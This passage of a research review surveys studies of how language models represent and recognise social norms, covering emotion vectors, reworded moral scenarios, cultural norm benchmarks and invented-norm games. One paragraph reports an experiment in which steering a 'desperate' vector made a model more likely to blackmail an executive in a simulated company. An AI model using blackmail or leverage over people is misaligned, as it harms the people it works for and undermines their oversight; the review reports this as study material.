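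The researchers also broke the directions down into narrower features using sparse autoencoders, networks that express a model's activity as a combination of a few recognisable parts. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, separate care features responded to physical suffering and emotional distress. Steering with the ten features closest to each foundation had a larger effect than steering with the whole direction in 17 of 20 cases. But some features had little to do with morality. One authority feature in the same model responded to job titles such as "assistant professor", and one sanctity feature responded most strongly to text about how the body breaks down drugs. A direction built from moral vignettes can therefore include a good deal about their subject matter.

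Steering adds evidence that a direction can influence what a model writes, but it does not show that the model relies on this direction without steering. The questionnaires measured which values the models endorsed, and a model can strongly endorse care without being good at spotting cruelty. To connect a direction to recognising norm violations, researchers would have to remove it and check whether the model then misses the corresponding kind of violation but still catches others.

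### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar method to study emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words, including "guilty", "ashamed", "embarrassed", "proud" and "grateful". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that feeling, without using the word or its direct synonyms. To get one vector per emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in unemotional text.

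They then gave the model 12 messages that each implied an emotion, and each message generally activated the vector for that emotion strongly. For example, the "guilty" vector responded when a user had forgotten their mother's birthday and she found out that they had been at a party, and the "angry" vector responded when a colleague had taken credit for the user's work. In another test, the researchers changed only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller. The "terrified" vector became more active when the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, although the user in the message felt great. The vectors therefore respond to what a situation means as well as to emotional words.

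Valence was the largest difference between the vectors, but it accounted for only 26% of their variation. A second difference, which roughly matched how intense or calm an emotion is, accounted for 15%. Much of the rest presumably separates emotions that are similar in both respects, which a model needs to do to tell guilt from other unpleasant feelings. Guilt and shame still seem to lie close together, as "shame" is among the five words whose probability the "guilty" vector raises most, along with "conscience" and "blamed".

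Norm violations usually involve at least two people with different feelings, such as a guilty blender owner and an angry neighbour. Sofroniew and colleagues found that, in dialogues, the model represented the speaker's emotion and the other person's along almost unrelated directions. When a text described one person as having one emotion and a friend as having another, a later mention of the friend reactivated the friend's emotion. The model used the same representations for users, the assistant and invented characters, which suggests that it learned them from stories and conversations before it became an assistant.

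The direct comparison with the base model is less conclusive. The researchers measured the same vectors in both versions just before the assistant's reply. Activity in the two versions correlated at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. Post-training made vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective" more active, and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. But activity at that point predicts the tone of the coming reply better than activity at the end of the user's message. The comparison therefore mixes how the model reads a situation with how it is about to respond, and post-training is meant to change the response. The same problem affects the 12 messages with implied emotions, which all activated "loving", probably because the assistant was about to answer kindly.

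The method is also somewhat circular. Claude wrote the stories that defined each emotion, so the guilt vector captures what Claude associates with guilt. Showing that people make the same associations requires separate evidence. The researchers provide some for valence and intensity, where the vectors correlated with human ratings of 45 emotions at 0.81 and 0.66 respectively, but not for the finer differences among social emotions.

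As with the moral foundations, steering showed that the vectors affect behaviour. In a simulated company, strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to blackmail an executive, and strengthening the "calm" vector made it less likely. Sofroniew and colleagues call such patterns "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything. The blackmail result also doesn't show that the vectors help the model recognise emotions, because a vector can push a model towards desperate acts without helping it notice desperation in someone else.

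Goldenberg and Gross (2026) reply to the study in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, arguing that the vectors are better described as representations of what emotion words mean. They see partial support for something like appraisal, because the model evaluates the context of a conversation and tracks its emotional significance. But they object to treating one consistent vector per emotion as a sign of distinct emotional states, because in people the same emotion goes with varying patterns of brain activity, and the same event can frighten one person and excite another.

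Their description does little to weaken the evidence on recognition, since a model that represents the meaning of "guilty" and applies it to a forgotten birthday has what it needs to name the emotion. The consistency they object to is also partly a product of the method. Averaging over 1,200 stories yields a single vector for guilt however much the stories differ, so the average cannot show whether the model allows for differences between people. A useful test would keep the event the same, such as the blender at 5 am, but vary the owner's character, and check whether "guilty" is active for a considerate owner and inactive for one who thinks the neighbours complain too much.

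## Reworded scenarios, other cultures and invented norms

A model that has learned a norm should be able to apply it to cases that were not in its training data. If it has learned the norm against making noise while the neighbours are asleep, it should flag making a smoothie before dawn as a violation, just as it flags running a blender at 5 am. It should stop doing so if "5 am" becomes "5 pm", although only one letter has changed. In a country with different quiet hours, it should apply the local rule. And if the residents of one building run blenders only on even-numbered days, a household robot there should be able to infer this rule from their reactions.

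High scores on well-known scenarios do not guarantee any of this, because a model may have read those scenarios, or very similar ones, along with people's judgments of them.

### A few changed words

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports an experiment with 30 one-sentence scenarios. Models' moral ratings had closely matched people's in earlier work, so the researchers changed a few words in each scenario to greatly change its meaning. For example, they took a scenario in which someone works on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and changed "wrongfully" to "rightfully".

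The researchers had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Their average rating of the campaign fell from 2.60 to −1.35 with the rewording, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.81. In another pair, someone helps a man in a wheelchair across a busy intersection in the original and into it in the reworded version. People's average rating fell from 3.32 to 1.76, and the model's fell from 3.76 to 3.60.

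The table shows the results for all four models. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B further trained on people's answers in psychology experiments.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Correlation between the rater's own two sets of ratings | Average change in rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
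| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

If a program ignored the rewording and repeated people's original ratings, its ratings would correlate at 0.54 with people's new ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini did no better. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated at 0.98 with people's ratings of the originals. Llama and Centaur did slightly better than such a program and changed their ratings more, but only about half as much as people did.

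The near-perfect agreement on the original scenarios is also less impressive than it looks. People's average ratings for 21 of the 30 originals fall into two tight groups, one between −3.5 and −2.0 and one between 2.6 and 3.4. A program that rated every act in the first group as −3 and every act in the second as 3 would correlate with people's ratings at 0.99. Such a test can show little more than that a model tells very good acts from very bad ones.

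The researchers conclude that models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning. This conclusion fits the two GPT models better than the other two, but even GPT-4o-mini's ratings sometimes changed with the meaning. It rated setting traps for stray cats at −3.96 and for rats at −1.59. People's ratings differed more, at −2.78 for cats and 1.24 for rats.

Some of the new sentences are also odd, such as the one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. The instructions included a warning that strange wording was not a mistake, but a model may still have treated it as one and judged the ordinary version of the sentence. People often disagreed about the new scenarios too. Their ratings of the one about rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 2.9 points on a scale only eight points wide.

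All four models are much older than the leading ones of late 2026. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) includes the newer GPT-5.1 in a related test. It measures how much people and models change their judgments of 20 scenarios after three kinds of addition, one of which spells out the consequences. The additions that changed people's judgments most were not the ones that changed GPT-5.1's most (rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.11). The match was closer for the older GPT-4o-mini (0.28 to 0.50). With 20 scenarios, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.23, so the newer model may not be worse.

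Models can miss a changed word, but they can also give too much weight to an added detail. When the researchers in that study added a mention of "sleepless nights and anxiety" to one scenario, models from the GPT-4 and Claude families completely reversed their judgments.

### What other countries approve of

Ramezani and Xu's *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) was an early test of whether models trained mainly on English text can identify what people in other countries approve of. It used two international surveys. The World Values Survey covered 19 topics, such as divorce and political violence, in 55 countries, and a Pew Research Center survey covered eight topics in 40 countries.

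Ramezani and Xu compared the probabilities that GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave to two endings of the same sentence, such as "always justifiable" and "never justifiable" after "In Brazil getting a divorce is". They averaged the log ratios for five such pairs into one score, which is higher when the model gives more probability to the approving endings. Without a country in the sentence, GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.85 with English speakers' ratings of 100 mostly uncontroversial acts. When the sentences named countries, the correlation with World Values Survey responses was 0.41 for GPT-3 and 0.21 for the largest GPT-2 model they used. Estimates were better for rich Western countries than for the rest. GPT-3 overestimated acceptance of political violence and of men beating their wives outside rich Western countries, and underestimated acceptance of homosexuality and divorce within them.

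Even the 0.41 correlation may overstate how well GPT-3 captured cultural differences. It covers every combination of topic and country, so a model can raise it just by rating violence as worse than divorce everywhere. Ramezani and Xu also tested whether the models could identify the topics on which countries differ most. GPT-3's estimates were not significantly related to the survey results, and it wrongly rated stealing as more controversial than abortion.

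Further training on survey answers raised GPT-2's correlation with the World Values Survey from 0.23 to 0.76 for countries left out of that training, and from 0.29 to 0.51 for topics left out of it. The smaller gain for new topics suggests that much of the improvement came from learning how people generally judge each topic. The training also lowered GPT-2's correlation with the English speakers' ratings from 0.80 to about 0.7.

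These models are now outdated, but some newer ones still have the same problem. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, had it with the etiquette stories when its only clue was the country's name.

### When someone would rather not follow the norm

A guest at a dinner in India may know that people wait for the host but prefer to start while the food is hot. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked models to choose between the local norm and the personal preference in thousands of such conflicts. Neither choice is simply right, so the test measures how much weight a model gives to a norm rather than whether it knows the norm.

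Llama-3.1-8B allowed the preference most often, followed by GPT-5.4-mini. Mistral-7B almost always chose the norm, even when both people in the scenario would have liked to ignore it. Models allowed preferences more often when they concerned identity or health than when they concerned habit or convenience. They also did so more often in Western and Latin American settings than in most Asian and Middle Eastern ones. That may reflect real differences in how strictly societies enforce norms, but it could equally reflect a stereotype.

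Borah and colleagues also compared base models with their tuned versions. Tuning made Llama much more likely to allow preferences and Qwen slightly more likely, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the norm. Post-training can therefore lead two assistants to give opposite advice about the dinner, even if both learned the same custom from text. Part of the change may be because base models generally handle multiple-choice questions poorly.

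In a study of people in five countries, participants agreed least when they judged scenarios set in their own culture. Models could match the majority's choice but, as in the study of expressed emotions, reproduced the range of people's answers poorly. Their estimates of how divided people were correlated with the real figures at 0.24 at best.

### Norms in open conversation

Most cultural tests offer a fixed set of answers, whereas people who use a chatbot ask it to write a toast, plan a trip or explain something. In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) looked for norm violations in replies to such requests. They distinguish norms for how people treat each other from norms that users may expect the AI to follow. A norm about arriving on time for a party can apply only to people, but a norm against prying into someone's finances can also apply to the AI.

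The method produces 40 prompts for each norm in NormAd, the collection that includes the story about Michael's empty plate, by combining four kinds of request with five ways of bringing in the norm (including one in which it is irrelevant), each with and without the country's name. One language model then picks the norms that apply to each prompt, and another checks whether the reply breaks them. A reply counts as breaking a norm between people if it encourages the user to violate that norm.

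| Model | Norms between people, country not named | Norms between people, country named | Norms for the AI, country not named | Norms for the AI, country named |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Only Gemini did clearly better when the country was named, and only on norms between people. All three models broke fewer norms of Western countries such as Sweden and the United States than of China or South Korea.

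These figures describe how the models behave, not how well they recognise violations by others. A model that can identify a custom might still leave it out of a travel plan. The rates also depend entirely on the verdicts of the judging models, which the researchers had not checked against those of human experts. If the judging models are less accurate about Korean norms than Swedish ones, their errors could explain some of the difference between countries. The researchers present the results as a demonstration of the method.

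### Which mug to pass

People also use norms to work out what others mean. Suppose a shared kitchen has one clean mug and two with old coffee in them. Someone who asks for a mug probably wants the clean one, but if they are washing up, they probably want a dirty one. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can use such norms to identify which object a speaker means.

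They wrote 120 scenes, showed them to 210 people, and kept the 51 in which the object that fitted the norm got the most votes or tied for the most. A program then varied the objects, places and people to produce 9,000 questions, 1,000 for each of nine cases. These cases include serving with clean items, not cleaning something someone is still using, and dealing with a hazard like broken glass before ordinary dirt.

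GPT-4.1 did best, choosing the expected object 57% of the time from the description alone. A version of the scene in formal logic raised this only to 60%, but when the prompt also listed the norms, it rose to 99.6%. GPT-4o-mini went from 43% to 51% and then 94%. The average for all twelve models stayed at 44% with the formal logic and rose to 71% when the norms were listed.

Abrams and colleagues take this to suggest that models do not know such norms but can follow them once told. However, people did not agree strongly on the answers. Across the 51 scenes, about 50% of participants' answers named only the expected object, 34% named it along with others, and 16% left it out. The researchers had already removed the scenes in which another object was more popular. So GPT-4.1's 57% is not clearly worse than human performance, although the two are hard to compare because participants could choose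 several objects.

The list of norms may also have indicated which of several reasonable answers the researchers had in mind. In a library with a dirty item and some books on the floor, "pick it up" could refer to the dirty item or a book. A model that chooses a book may still have learned that people clear away dirty things. The 9,000 questions also repeat the same few norms, so a model that applies one norm differently can lose up to 1,000 points.

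### Made-up rules for joining a debate

To test whether models can learn a norm rather than recall one, researchers have invented norms that no model can have read about. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a small model, Gemma-3 4B, can join a group of two GPT-5-nano agents by working out what they require before they will talk to it. The group discusses difficult exam questions, and the newcomer answers more of them correctly when it can read the others' reasoning.

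The group follows one of 48 arbitrary norms, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". Each discussion lasts three rounds. If the newcomer's last message followed the norm, the others share their reasoning. Otherwise they reply "No response." Over 50 questions, the newcomer gradually shifts from mostly watching to mostly taking part.

A newcomer with only a memory of the last ten discussions almost never learned the norm, even in a version that used Claude Sonnet. But its instructions did not mention a norm. They told it to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if the others would not engage, which might lead it to be friendlier or explain itself better.

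Wynn and colleagues then added a second step, in which another model analyses earlier discussions and edits the newcomer's message before the group receives it. The simplest of the four versions they tried, which only edits the message to match the group's way of writing, did best, with 61% of messages following the norm. Results also varied by model, with Gemma 4 31B averaging 69% over the four versions, compared with about 35% for Qwen3 8B and GPT-5-nano.

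Part of the difficulty was in carrying out the norm, since a model could identify a counting rule and still miscount. Messages complied 61% of the time when the norm required a small insertion, such as a symbol, but only 17% of the time when it required an exact count, such as using the word "true" exactly twice.

### Copying habits that nobody enforces

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members of the group habits that had no effect on whether they accepted the newcomer. The editing models copied these habits too. In one case the only norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the model inferred that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Versions that followed the real norm better also tended to copy more of these habits.

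Copying everything is a sensible precaution when it has no penalty and messages are rejected without a reason. The simplest version was also told to match the patterns in the group's messages, so its copying followed its prompt. The results from two other versions are more informative. One compared accepted messages with rejected ones, and the second tracked what the other agents seemed to expect. Both copied fewer habits but still could not reliably separate them from the norm.

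In a last experiment, copying put the newcomer at a disadvantage. Its messages were limited to 200 words, and the others had long-winded habits, such as beginning with a Shakespearean sonnet. Both the newcomer and the editing model knew about the limit, but most versions kept copying, and their exam scores and compliance with the norm fell sharply. With Gemma 4 31B, both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with research on young children, who also copy pointless actions but do so less when it puts them at a disadvantage.

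### A café with hidden rules

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models in a simulated grid world, in places such as a café or a library. A newcomer has two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. The others follow one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as leaving only by the left door, queuing in a zigzag, moving only on even-numbered turns or choosing seats according to their shirt colour. Anyone can break the norm, but a red X that everyone can see then appears on them.

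The newcomer has 200 turns in the café to learn the norm and records its best guess in words. It then faces new episodes, in which it cannot change that guess. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without violating the norm. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so a program that ignores the norm scores zero.

| Newcomer | Joint success, same café | Joint success, new place | Goals reached, same café |
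|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | 51% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 41% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 17% | 90% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3% | 4% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 91% | 89% | 100% |
| Best human attempts | 88% | 88% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it was told the norm, so most of its failures came from not working it out. The human figure uses the best result for each norm, which Li and colleagues report to show that the task is possible. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, about four people per norm, and the typical person may have done much worse.

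The models learned mostly from their own mistakes. Their guesses improved less after someone else received a red X, and hardly at all after others behaved acceptably. GPT-5.6 Sol once guessed that nobody was allowed to move within six squares of a member of another group. Over the next 56 turns, others made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model dropped this guess only when one of its own moves received a red X. It could see only the last ten turns at a time, but those would still have contained about 30 counterexamples on average.

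Claude Opus 5 often found the right rule and added others. In one case it correctly described a bent queue but also concluded that it should keep away from the doorways. Of the rules in its final guesses, 43% had no basis in the norm.

Irrelevant habits misled GPT-5.6 Sol less than they misled the smaller models in the debates. Li and colleagues took eight norms that it had followed perfectly and gave everyone else a harmless habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six. On one of the other two, it mistook the pauses for a rule about queueing and giving way, and missed that one of the doors was forbidden.

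### Training on some norms and testing on others

Li and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Before training, it had no joint successes. The best method trained it both to choose acceptable moves and to judge other agents' moves, and raised its joint success rate to 13.7%, or 7 of 51 episodes (three for each of the 17 norms). Training on other agents' moves alone brought no improvement, and none of the methods made the model noticeably better at learning from what others did.

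The original 0% is weak evidence about norms in particular, because the untrained model reached fewer than a quarter of its goals. The experiment is also too small to show what the same training would do for a model like Claude Opus 5.

### Knowing a norm and learning one

Failure on an invented norm is not evidence that a model doesn't know familiar ones, because the researchers designed these tests so that such knowledge would not help. Someone with good manners at home may still take a while to notice that everyone in an unfamiliar café leaves by the left door. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 91% when told the norm, so it probably can follow social rules. The reworded scenarios are stronger evidence against claims that models understand familiar norms, because they require no local knowledge. For example, anyone who understands why people campaign for wrongly convicted prisoners should notice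 when a scenario is changed so that the prisoners are guilty.

The invented norms count against a broader claim, that models trained on enough text about social life can infer the norms of any group. Neuman and Cohen hoped to find violations through people's emotional reactions, without a list of rules. In the simulated café, a red X serves as the reaction and marks every violation, yet the models often could not identify which rule someone had broken. A program that detects anger or shame in a story may likewise detect that something has gone wrong but be unable to identify what.

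How much this matters depends on the norm. Wynn and colleagues argue that norms are too numerous and change too quickly for a model to learn them all in advance. That is a problem for a robot in a new workplace or an agent in an online community with its own customs. It is less of a problem for recognising that running a blender at 5 am is rude, because people have explained this in writing many times.

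The tests of invented norms also require other skills, such as tracking positions on a grid or counting turns for some of the café's rules, and counting words in the debates. A fairer comparison with familiar norms would use the same kind of short story for both. Researchers could describe several evenings in an unfamiliar building, including who ran a blender, on which day and how the neighbours reacted, and then ask whether running one tonight would break a rule. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the strongest models in any of these experiments with invented norms, and newer models have since appeared. The gap of more than 30 percentage points between Gemini and Claude suggests that the ability varies a good deal even among leading models.
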